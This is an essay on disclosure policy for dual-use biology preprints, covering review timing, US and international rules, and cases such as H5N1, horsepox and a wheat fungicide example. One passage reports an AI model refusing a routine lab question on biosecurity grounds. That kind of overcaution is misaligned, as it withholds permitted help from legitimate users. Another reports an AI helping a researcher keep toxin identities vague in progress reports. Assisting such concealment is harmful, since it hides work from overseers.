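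Later figures in *Exploding, Impacting*, a post on the blog quantixed, suggest that views come sooner. Cell biology preprints posted in the first nine months of 2024 received half of their views within four or five days and about three quarters within a month. These figures probably overstate early readership, because none of the preprints had been online for more than nine months and a "view" could be a glance at the abstract.

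The wheat team's review committee meets a month after posting. By then, a typical bioRxiv paper would have been downloaded dozens of times, and most of its early readers would have found it. Removing the paper on the first afternoon would do more good, since that might be before most people had read it and before some of the automated copying. It still could not guarantee that nobody had the paper, and the third premise is only that removal cannot guarantee this.

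### A worked example

The first three premises do not quite prove that a review must come before posting. Reviews delay papers, most of which are harmless. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the chance of harm and on how well the review works.

Suppose that posting a paper now is worth 12 points to science and the public, and posting it after a review is worth 10. If the paper is harmful, posting it does 100 points of harm. The review catches 80% of harmful papers, and the authors never post those. These numbers are invented, and only the relationship between them matters.

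Take a paper with a 10% chance of being harmful. Posting it now yields 12 points minus a tenth of 100, which is 2.

Reviewing the paper first yields 10 points in the 90% of cases where it is harmless, which adds 9 to the average. In 8% of cases the review catches a harmful paper, and the result is zero. In the remaining 2% the review misses the harm, the authors post the paper, and the result is 10 minus 100, which subtracts 1.8. The average is 7.2, so reviewing first is much better.

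If posting could be reversed, researchers could post at once and have the same review afterward. It would catch the same 80% of harmful papers, which would then vanish as if nobody had ever seen them. The harmless cases would contribute 90% of 12, or 10.8, and the missed cases would subtract about 1.8. Posting first would then yield about 9, more than reviewing first.

| Chance that the paper is harmful | Post now, no recall | Review first | Post now, with 80% recall |
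|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.0 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| 2.8% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected value of posting now is 12 − 100*p* without recall, and the expected value of reviewing first is 10 − 28*p*. Reviewing first is therefore better when *p* is above 2 ÷ 72, or about 2.8%. If the preprint could be recalled, the expected value of posting now would be 12 − 29.6*p*, which is higher than that of reviewing first whatever the value of *p*. In this example, then, reviewing first can be better only because a posted preprint cannot be recalled.

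The case can hold even if recall sometimes works. If the chance of harm is 10%, recall would have to undo about 59% of harmful postings for posting first to do as well as reviewing first. If harm rose in proportion to views, and three quarters of views came in the first month, a perfect removal after a month would prevent only a quarter of the harm. Harm surely doesn't follow views that closely, since a single reader could be enough and might take years to act, but a withdrawal notice still seems unlikely to undo 59% of harmful postings.

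The example shows that a paper can be worth reviewing even when it is very probably harmless, because 2.8% is a small chance. It doesn't support reviewing every paper. A paper with a 1% chance of causing harm on this scale should go up immediately, and the chance for most biology papers is far lower. Authors still have to estimate that chance before they post, but for most papers a few minutes' thought would be enough.

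The break-even point depends on how bad the harm would be and how much value is lost by waiting. If harm cost 1,000 points instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to about 0.25%. If waiting reduced the paper's value more, so that posting after review was worth only 6 points, it would rise to about 8%. That could easily happen in an epidemic, or if the resistant fungus were already spreading and plant breeders needed to know before the next planting. A lost season cannot be undone either, but authors who hold a paper back can still post it later, whereas they cannot reverse a decision to post.

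### Preprints that hardly anyone reads

One objection is that release is a matter of degree, and that it is misleading to treat an obscure upload like a front-page story. Most preprints have small audiences, and one that nobody opens does no harm. If the wheat paper had 73 downloads in its first month, nearly all would probably come from plant scientists, and the chance that one came from a saboteur would be tiny. A talk to 300 people might spread the finding further.

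The objection is right that harm depends on who reads a paper. It is weaker as a reason to put off a review, because the authors cannot control how many people read the paper or who they are. Abdill and Blekhman found that some preprints got most of their downloads in their sixth month or later. A journal's acceptance or a newspaper article could bring readers to the wheat paper long after the team had decided that nobody was interested.

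Average readership is also a poor guide to what a determined person will find. Somebody who wants to defeat a fungicide will search for it by name, and may find what they need in a paper with ten readers as well as in one with ten thousand. AI tools make this easier because they can search the literature from a loosely worded question and read far more papers than a person could. The servers provide bulk files so that software can read every paper, however obscure.

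Smith and Sandbrink note that better computational methods are already making biological data more useful to people who would misuse them, so a dataset that nobody could exploit when it was posted may not stay harmless. Better search tools help plant breeders find a preprint's warning as well as helping people who would misuse it, so they do not always make posting worse. Still, authors should be slower to count on obscurity, especially for a finding that will stay dangerous for years.

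Obscurity can still change the decision. In the worked example, if a paper has a 4% chance of causing harm, reviewing it first scores 8.9 points and posting it at once scores 8. If its authors could be sure that a tiny readership halved the chance to 2%, posting at once would score 10 and reviewing first 9.4. But they would need to be right about the readership for as long as the finding could do damage.

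## The case for deciding on disclosure before a paper exists

Even a review held the day before posting comes late in a project. When the wheat team finishes its manuscript, it already has a resistant fungus in a freezer, about fifteen people have heard the result, and the student who presented it probably needs the paper for a thesis. A reviewer who objects then can ask the team to cut a passage or delay posting, but it is too late to ask for a different experiment.

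People who take the third position want researchers and funders to make the main decision about disclosure when they design a project and agree to fund it. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) argue for this partly because preprints bypass journal review. They want scientists, funders and publishers to consider misuse at every stage, from first idea to finished paper.

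Starting early also lets a funder choose a safer route to the same benefit. Musunuri and colleagues give the example of vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier, which work less well in people already immune to the carrier. Scientists can try to engineer carriers that escape this immunity, but someone might apply what they learn to a dangerous virus. Vaccines based on mRNA avoid the problem and carry few risks of that kind. A funder who backs the mRNA work never has to decide whether anyone should publish the riskier findings.

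The drawback is that reviewers know least about the danger when they have the most power to change the work.

| Stage | What reviewers can still change | What they know about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Design and funding | The experiment, and the plan for sharing results | What experts predict |
| During the work | Whether it continues, and who hears about it | Early results |
| Finished manuscript | Content, timing and readership | The result, and roughly how hard it would be to repeat |
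| After posting | Later versions only | The result, and what critics make of it |

### The H5N1 dispute

The best-known late review was of two finished manuscripts. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team sent *Science* its paper on the airborne H5N1 virus, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent *Nature* a paper on a similar one. Both teams had tested their viruses on ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its panel of outside advisers on dual-use research, to review both papers before publication.

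In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the work's public health purpose and their safety measures. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

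Fouchier had already presented the main result at a flu conference in Malta that September, and reporters had picked it up during the autumn. Editors, referees, board members and officials had read the manuscripts. Anyone who followed the news knew that such a result was possible, so what Bostrom calls the idea hazard had already spread, and the board was trying to contain the data.

Three months later, at the end of March 2012, the NSABB considered revised manuscripts and reversed its position, recommending publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February had already favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The revisions made the results look less alarming, particularly because Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board now judged that the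 papers would not immediately help anyone to cause harm, and that health officials could use them to watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to share the details only with selected scientists, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, once he had his Dutch export licence.

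A supporter of open publication could reasonably say the system worked, because the board learned more and corrected itself. The dispute also shows that a board has few choices at that stage. This one could either approve papers that half the field had heard about or ask for cuts that nobody knew how to administer.

Both teams had set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have foreseen the dangerous result from the proposals. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that officials commissioned a large study only after the controversy broke out. He campaigns against this kind of research, but the dates are consistent with his account, since the consultancy Gryphon Scientific published that study in 2016, four years after the papers.

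Other late reviews have mostly ended the same way. Musunuri and colleagues list disputes over the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, another bird flu, H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox, and in each case editors or advisers decided to publish. The exceptions are the botulinum papers from which the authors cut sequence data, and some manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax that another journal rejected on security grounds. These cases suggest that late reviewers seldom stop a paper once it exists, but we can't tell from them whether the reviewers are too lenient or most of the papers deserved to appear.

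### The questions in the 2024 guidance

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government issued policies on risky biology in 2012, 2014 and 2017. The 2017 policy set up a panel in the health department to examine certain proposals before the department funded them. According to the American magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Outsiders have had trouble judging the panel's work. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called on the department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risk.

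The United States Government's May 2024 guidance contains the most detailed official method for deciding how to share a risky finding. Part G, on "responsible communication", is mainly for lead researchers and their universities' review committees. It opens with the claim that a communication strategy works better if researchers adopt it when they propose the research than if they wait until publication. The guidance cites no evidence for this, although the H5N1 dispute is an obvious example.

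Reviewers start with the risks. They consider whether the information is new, and whether it exposes a weakness in public health, farming or security, or a way around existing safeguards. The wheat team's paper would do both, because it would show that farmers' main fungicide can fail. Next, reviewers estimate how much skill and equipment someone would need to repeat the work, how soon someone could misuse it, and whether a defence could be ready first. A saboteur might need one growing season, but a new fungicide could take many years to develop.

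Under the guidance, reviewers also consider whether the paper might cause public anxiety, misunderstanding or loss of trust, or lead to exaggerated news stories. They then consider the same points for a heavily cut version, which is sensible because a paper with an obvious gap can alarm people more than a complete one.

To assess the benefits, reviewers consider who could use the information, how much good it might do and when, and whether other scientists need it. Plant breeders would want the wheat result immediately, even if a resistant crop were years away.

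Reviewers then weigh the two sides. They identify what is new, which could be a result, a method, or a combination of already public facts. They consider whether the people who would benefit would also bear the risk. In the wheat case, a fungicide company might profit from the warning while poor farmers who depend on the old product bear most of the risk. Reviewers must also say whether the information is easier to use for good than for harm, and why.

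This could be hard for a committee with no security expertise. It also leaves a lot to judgment. The guidance describes its risk assessment as mostly qualitative and sets no score above which a team must withhold something, so two careful committees could answer every question the same way and still disagree about what to do.

### Five options and a choice of timing

After weighing the risks and benefits, the reviewers choose one or more of five options. The default is to share as much as possible while managing the risk.

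| Option | What it involves | What the wheat team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Share in full | Communicate the work as it stands | Post the whole manuscript and the sequence data |
| Add context | Share everything, with an account of its value, the safety measures and how the authors weighed the risk | Add a section on how to monitor fields for resistance |
| Withhold details | Share the rest openly, and delete the worrying part or put it behind an access request | Report that resistance exists but keep back the genetic change |
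| Share with selected parties | Name the recipients and the channel, and perhaps give the remainder only to the funder | Tell breeders, fungicide makers and plant health agencies |
| Do not share | Keep the results from everyone outside the project | File the result and stop |

The NSABB's first advice on H5N1 combined the second and third options. Withholding details works only if the useful part of a paper makes sense without the dangerous part and someone can run the access system.

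Adding context seems to me the weakest protection against misuse. It may reassure the public and help honest readers, but it leaves every technical detail in the paper. Explaining why the authors worried about a particular result could even create an attention hazard.

The reviewers also decide whether the team shares its work immediately or waits for a clearly defined, agreed endpoint, such as a change that greatly reduces the risk. The wheat team might agree to post its preprint once a replacement fungicide is on sale. An agreed endpoint protects the authors as well as the public, since without one a temporary delay can easily become permanent.

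Finally, the reviewers check whether their plan reduces the risk enough, creates new risks, will be hard to enforce, or needs a fallback. The wheat team would need a fallback because a rival laboratory could find the same genetic change and post it next month. In that case, the team might as well publish its advice on monitoring fields immediately.

Part G applies to communication by any route, so it covers preprints without naming them. The guidance also gave researchers a reason to plan ahead, because funding agencies were to consider responsible communication when deciding whether to approve the riskiest category of work.

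Many of the people who would have had to apply the 2024 policy disliked it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording vague and complained that agencies had not explained how it would work. Some worried that two universities would read the same rules in opposite ways.

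### The policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, noted it was unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

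The United States Government's new policy bans federal money for the most dangerous research, whereas the 2024 policy mostly let risky research proceed under a plan. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". The ban covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work on a biological agent that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. One of the seven is resistance to a treatment useful in medicine or farming. If the wheat team had planned to engineer its resistant fungus with US federal money, the funder might have had to refuse.

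Before applying, the lead researcher must decide whether a proposal meets the definition and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official at the university certifies that the application is accurate. Researchers must consider informational as well as physical risks, and under the policy, an information hazard is among the serious consequences that can bring a project within the ban. A danger that lies mainly in what readers could learn therefore matters before anyone does the experiment.

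If the work might meet the definition, the university's review committee and the researcher prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the work, the committee and researcher write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, which go to a new independent review board. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies, the same board will serve every federal agency. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and national security. It should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.

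The policy relies heavily on the lead researcher's honesty and judgment. Agencies check the attestations, and each year the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of those that answer "no". The penalties, which include loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life-science money, may deter lying but can't prevent honest misreadings of the definition. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

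The policy offers little guidance to a researcher who already has a risky result. It drops its predecessor's five options and choice of timing. The plan for reducing risk may include telling "journal publishers" about a paper before submitting it. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that the funder imposed, and the status of the university's review, but only if a "publication outlet" advises them to flag relevant work in their cover letters. The policy doesn't define "publication outlet". In ordinary English the term might include a preprint server, but authors write cover letters to journal editors.

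Another sentence could apply to preprints. Under it, research institutions are to "avoid public release" of information that compromises national security or the safety and security of life-science research. Read literally, that would cover a dangerous preprint on a public server. But the sentence comes at the end of a passage about how universities monitor and report research that the government did not fund, and it includes no review or test, so it would give little help to a scientist deciding whether to post.

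The brevity makes some sense if reviewers have already removed the dangerous experiments, since dangerous results should then be rare. Under the policy, a risk plan cannot be used to permit such experiments. This approach relies on reviewers foreseeing which experiments could produce dangerous results.

Funding agencies could close the gap by requiring a further review before a team posts a preprint. The policy already anticipates that they will attach conditions about information to some grants. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers issued on 28 July, promised guidance within 120 days of the policy, by 17 November. In early September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's requirements as forthcoming, and work that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remained on hold. No agency's guidance had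 come to light by early December 2026. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees, so the first committees may start work without knowing whether they are responsible for preprints.

### Oversight outside the United States

Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, describes the WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) as non-binding guidance, for countries to adapt, on how governments should manage risk across the life sciences and throughout the research life cycle. The US policy is narrower, but an agency can cut off funding to a university that breaks it, whereas no one can penalise a scientist under the WHO framework.

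Zhang also proposes a three-phase national programme that draws on the WHO's framework. Universities would start screening research for misuse in the first year. Safeguards for communicating results would come in the last phase, after three years or more, and Zhang rates the evidence for them as mainly the author's own synthesis of related work. This order fits the case for early control, since a country that can manage only one check should probably start with proposals, but it would leave preprints without any specific safeguard for years.

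Canada goes further than the United States by requiring every institution that works with pathogens or toxins to assess the potential for misuse, whoever pays for the research, according to Musunuri and colleagues. Few countries do anything similar. Musunuri and colleagues also list index scores for the ten countries that published the most papers on COVID-19 between January 2020 and July 2021. The index measures how well each country oversees dual-use research and screens orders for synthetic DNA. The United States scored 50 out of 100, and Britain, Canada and Australia scored 33.3. China, Italy, India, Spain, Germany and France scored zero.

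The index is crude, and those countries may have laws it misses. Still, a researcher in any of them can post on the same servers as an American, and readers everywhere get the paper at the same moment. Controls on funding apply only within the funder's country, so a strict American rule would not keep a finding off bioRxiv if a laboratory elsewhere could produce it.

### The Boston University preprint

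On 14 October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint on bioRxiv about a hybrid coronavirus. They had combined part of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the virus to learn why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the laboratory mice infected with it. Newspapers reported this within days, often without mentioning that the early strain had killed 100%.

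Officials at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which the preprint listed as a funder, said they had learned of the experiment from the press. Emily Erbelding, who directed the relevant division, told the health news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this work. NIH then began examining whether the experiment should have gone through the review that the 2017 policy required before funding.

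Boston University replied that it had done nothing wrong. Its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the research. The university had paid for the experiments itself, and it said the federal grants had supported only tools and methods the team used. It also argued that the work had not made the virus more dangerous, because the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original strain.

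People who want early control can point out that the funder asked its questions after the paper was public. If the answers had revealed a serious danger, it would have been too late to withhold the paper. But the university's committee had reviewed the project beforehand, so the failure, if there was one, was that local reviewers and the federal funder had different information.

The funder, NIH, also learned of the work through the preprint. Without it, NIH might have found out only when *Nature* published the paper in January 2023, or not at all. Posting can therefore expose gaps in oversight that officials would otherwise miss. This is an uncomfortable way to find them, because posting also releases the findings, but a strict rule against posting would lose this benefit of openness.

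Preregistration might let funders learn of such experiments sooner. A scientist who preregisters a study files its aims and methods with a dated registry before starting, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Smith and Sandbrink suggest assessing the risk of misuse at this stage, since the researcher is already describing the experiment. The registry could ask about risk on the same form and send worrying plans to a reviewer. In the Boston case, a dated plan that the funder could read would have settled what the team had disclosed and when.

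A public plan for a dangerous experiment is itself a disclosure. Even if it contains no results, a capable reader could learn from it which idea somebody thought worth trying. The wheat team's registration, for example, might name the gene the team expected to matter. A registry that screened for misuse would have to do so before making plans public, and keep some private until the work was over. Otherwise it would face the same problem as a preprint server, with less information to judge by.

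### Results that nobody predicted

Early review works best when the experiment is meant to produce the dangerous result, as in the H5N1 experiments. Sometimes the result is a surprise. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier, even to vaccinated animals. A committee reviewing their proposal would have seen a pest-control project.

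Musunuri and colleagues favour early review but concede that many concerns become apparent only when scientists write up their results for publication. A team may not see how its findings fit together until someone drafts the discussion section. Even a careful review at the design stage would miss these cases.

The 2026 policy requires the lead researcher to halt federally funded work immediately if it unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and to notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result risk the same five-year exclusion as those who break other parts of the policy.

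The rule stops the experiment, but the policy does not cover the results. Suppose the wheat team discovers on a Thursday that its fungus has become resistant. It stops work and makes all the required reports by Friday. The reporting rule would still allow it to post its findings on Monday. The agency could ask the team to wait, and most scientists would surely agree, but this would depend on the agency calling in time and the team being willing. A rule that paused disclosure along with the work would fill the gap, provided it also set a deadline for the agency's decision.

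The pause would give researchers a reason not to look too closely at whether a surprise result meets the definition, since a result that does could freeze their work and perhaps their papers. Gillum and colleagues cite a finding by Basbug and colleagues that lead researchers with high standing in their institutions often resist safety requirements. The penalty for failing to recognise a danger encourages researchers to check, but an agency would have to prove that the researcher should have seen it.

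### Research that funders do not control

A funder can attach conditions only to its own money. The United States Government tries to cover privately funded research through universities, nearly all of which take federal grants. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including work that a charity or company pays for, against the policy's definitions. Once a year it must report any privately funded work that is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research.

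NIH would probably have learned of an experiment like Boston University's from the annual report, though perhaps not in time, because a team could finish the work and post a preprint months before the report was due. The policy also does not forbid such research when it is privately funded, though it strongly encourages universities to develop procedures for preventing it. Laboratories that take no federal money need only consider whether ignoring the policy might hurt their chances of getting some later.

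The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy itself, Congress would have to pass new legislation to stop all such research, and a group of officials is to explore the options. In 2024, participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues studied worried that rules tied to federal money would push risky work towards places with less oversight. If they were right, strict grant conditions could mean that the most dangerous preprints come from researchers who answer to no public funder.

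Even when early control works, refusing to fund a project loses whatever it would have found, including its benefits, whereas cutting a paragraph from a finished paper leaves the rest of the knowledge intact. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. These warnings may be wrong, but it would be hard to tell without results from the experiments that were never done.

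Funders are hardest to rely on in computational biology. The United States Government's policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an organism designed on a computer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Officials from several agencies will monitor research that combines biology and artificial intelligence, but monitoring does not require them to make a decision about any particular paper.

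There are good reasons for the exemption. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, most such work is useful and harmless, and a ban would be hard to define. But a laboratory that studies a live virus can do harm through an escape as well as through a paper, and containment and funding bans deal best with escapes. A computational team produces only code, data and predictions, and under the 2026 policy it can usually post all of them without anyone having reviewed the project for misuse.

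## The case for posting openly by default

The fourth position is that open posting should be the default. People who hold it would mostly be glad that a computational team can post its work without asking anyone. They think anyone who wants to delay the wheat team's preprint has to explain who could misuse it, how, and why a delay would help, and that the team does not have to prove the preprint is safe. The position allows exceptions, so its defenders only need to show that these should be rare.

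### A steroid in the summer of 2020

The best figures on the value of fast sharing concern dexamethasone, a common steroid. In June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The Prime Minister announced the result on 16 June, the researchers posted a preprint on medRxiv later that month, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper in mid-July.

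*Rapid translation of COVID-19 preprint data into critical care practice*, by Burrell, Neto and colleagues, tracked how often doctors gave steroids in Australian intensive care units, where national guidelines had advised against routine use. According to Healio's *COVID-19 preprint data led to ‘immediate, dramatic change’ in critical care practice* (2020), 29.5% of patients received steroids before the preprint and 92% after it. The figure rose only to 95.8% after journal publication, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

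Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated how many more patients would have died if doctors had waited for the journal article. About 5,800 patients who could safely take dexamethasone entered British hospitals in the month after the announcement. Knowlson and Torgerson calculated that 1,490 of them would have died without the drug and 1,230 with it, a difference of 260. Their more cautious estimate was over 200 lives saved, and they found only trivial differences between the June data and the journal article. The estimate assumes that every hospital adopted the drug immediately, and some of the benefit came from the press announcement. *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19* gives a much larger figure, about 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, but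 that is the drug's potential effect, and doctors would have learned of the drug in July anyway.

Speed also had drawbacks. In Australia, steroid use rose from 4% to about 67% among patients who needed no help with breathing, a group in which the trial had not shown a benefit. *Rise of the preprint* (Watson, 2022) reports that fraudulent studies also spread at an unprecedented pace.

The dexamethasone result shows the benefit of sharing findings quickly, but nobody could turn it into a weapon, so it doesn't show that dangerous findings should be shared as quickly. Studies of how the coronavirus mutates are more relevant to that question. Some identified changes that help the virus escape antibodies, which could guide vaccine makers or someone trying to engineer a worse strain. Musunuri and colleagues count these studies as dual-use, but also report that developers quickly used some of the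 findings, for example to adapt vaccines to circulating variants.

### Who loses when authors hold back

The wheat team could warn the plant breeders it knows, but it could not list everyone who might help, such as a government agronomist two continents away or a chemist with a half-tested fungicide. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between minefields and open-source software. An army keeps its minefields secret because outsiders can teach it little about them, whereas programmers publish their code partly because outsiders find and fix its flaws. Defenders of open posting think most science is more like open-source software.

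Early readers also catch errors, as they did with the tardigrade genome. This matters for a risky finding because a false alarm is itself harmful. If the wheat team had misread contaminated samples, farmers might abandon a fungicide that still worked.

Private sharing tends to favour people the authors already know. A large seed company would probably get the sequence data, while a public breeding station in a poor country might never hear the data existed, even if farmers there depended most on the old fungicide. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, point out that open-data policies and dual-use policies each place a moral duty on scientists, and that people rarely discuss the two together. A researcher can therefore be obliged both to share all their data and to withhold some of it.

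Restrictions can also stop honest users and nobody else. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher putting a routine question about preparing patient samples to several AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and one of the two best answers cost five cents. This was a single question marked by one expert. It is also weaker evidence about preprints, because the answer was already scattered through the literature, while the wheat team's result is not available anywhere else until the team shares it.

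Defenders of openness often say that a worrying paper mostly repeats published information. This is sometimes true, and removing the familiar parts then only inconveniences honest readers. But a paper can also combine scattered facts into something new, or draw attention to them. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) describes how the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, led to news coverage that spelled out what the published methods implied.

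### Security as an excuse

If scientists can withhold details by calling them dangerous, some will do so for other reasons. A team could avoid replication of weak data or keep a valuable dataset from rivals, and a university could keep an embarrassing experiment quiet. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness lets outsiders see which projects laboratories are pursuing, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account. NIH learned of the Boston University experiment through this kind of openness.

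Outsiders can struggle to tell caution from evasion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in a national programme who was redesigning toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. The researcher may have been hiding the work or protecting it, and Anthropic does not allege an intent to cause harm. Either way, someone with only the reports could not have checked the science.

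The argument rests more on incentives than on documented cases, and it justifies checking security claims, not ignoring them. A funder could send the withheld details to an independent expert in confidence, and the team could report this in the preprint and say when it would reconsider withholding them. A team with a real concern would lose little by agreeing.

### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

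Both sides can use Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to argue about particular findings. It compares how much publication helps people who would misuse a result with how much it helps people who would protect against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it because AI researchers were borrowing arguments for disclosure from computer security without checking that those arguments applied to AI. The framework leaves out every other benefit of science, so an unfavorable comparison alone doesn't mean that authors should withhold a paper.

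Publishing a finding gives attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or heard of it from one another anyway. It also gives them little if they cannot use it, perhaps because they don't read research or because the paper supplies only one of many things they need. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. Who falls in that zone depends on what authors release. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, while ready-made code helps people with much less skill.

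Defenders, like attackers, may already know the finding or be unable to use it, in which case publishing it helps them little. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people will look for a fix, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be distributed.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common defence of posting, that another team will soon publish the same thing. Any team could say this about the others, so they recommend asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also set aside the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, presumably because many small additions can add up.

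Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web browser that exposes users' passwords. Attackers may well find it too, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The browser's maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically, so the researcher should tell the company first and the public once the fix is ready. Some users will still update late, and Anthropic describes criminals rushing to exploit flaws that companies have just patched.

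Flaws outside software can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

The horsepox paper, published in January 2018 by David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues, is harder to judge. Horsepox does not infect people, but Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the paper made it technically easier to recreate smallpox and that its benefits did not justify this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concluded that the work demanded so much skill that many would-be attackers could not use it, and that even experts would need further research to apply it to smallpox. The two assessments are compatible. Probably few people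 are skilled enough to misuse the paper but not skilled enough to do without it, but those people are the most worrying ones.

Smallpox vaccines exist, though few people under 40 have had one. Esvelt proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, because existing screening did not cover most of the firms that make it. Publication helped make the case for better screening, but companies around the world would have to adopt it.

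| | Browser flaw | Horsepox synthesis | Wheat fungus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often | Only a few experts | Some plant scientists could |
| Who could use it? | Many people, once someone writes a tool | Highly skilled virologists | Trained plant scientists |
| Is there a fix? | Yes, usually complete | Partial: vaccines and DNA screening | Partial: monitoring now, a new fungicide later |
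| How does the fix spread? | Automatically, within days or weeks | Firm by firm and country by country | Farm by farm, over several seasons |
| Whom does prompt publication favour? | Defenders, once the fix is ready | Probably attackers, until screening improves | Defenders for the warning, attackers for the exact genetic change |

The last row is a judgment, and a specialist might fill it in differently. It suggests that defenders of open posting have a strong case in software but should be more cautious about extending it to biology.

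### Whether information is the barrier

Another argument for openness is that a lack of information seldom stops people from causing harm. Laboratory work also requires *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to convey in written instructions. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, one more preprint adds little danger.

Experiments with AI models offer a partial test, because a model can explain the literature to someone who could not follow it alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that mimic how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading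 AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not significant. The AI group did better at growing cells and got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

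The internet group may be the more interesting one for preprints. Its members could search preprint servers and the rest of the open web, yet about 93% of them failed. Open literature was clearly not enough for most of these beginners to succeed in eight weeks.

The trial cannot support a much stronger conclusion. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It included no skilled scientists, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

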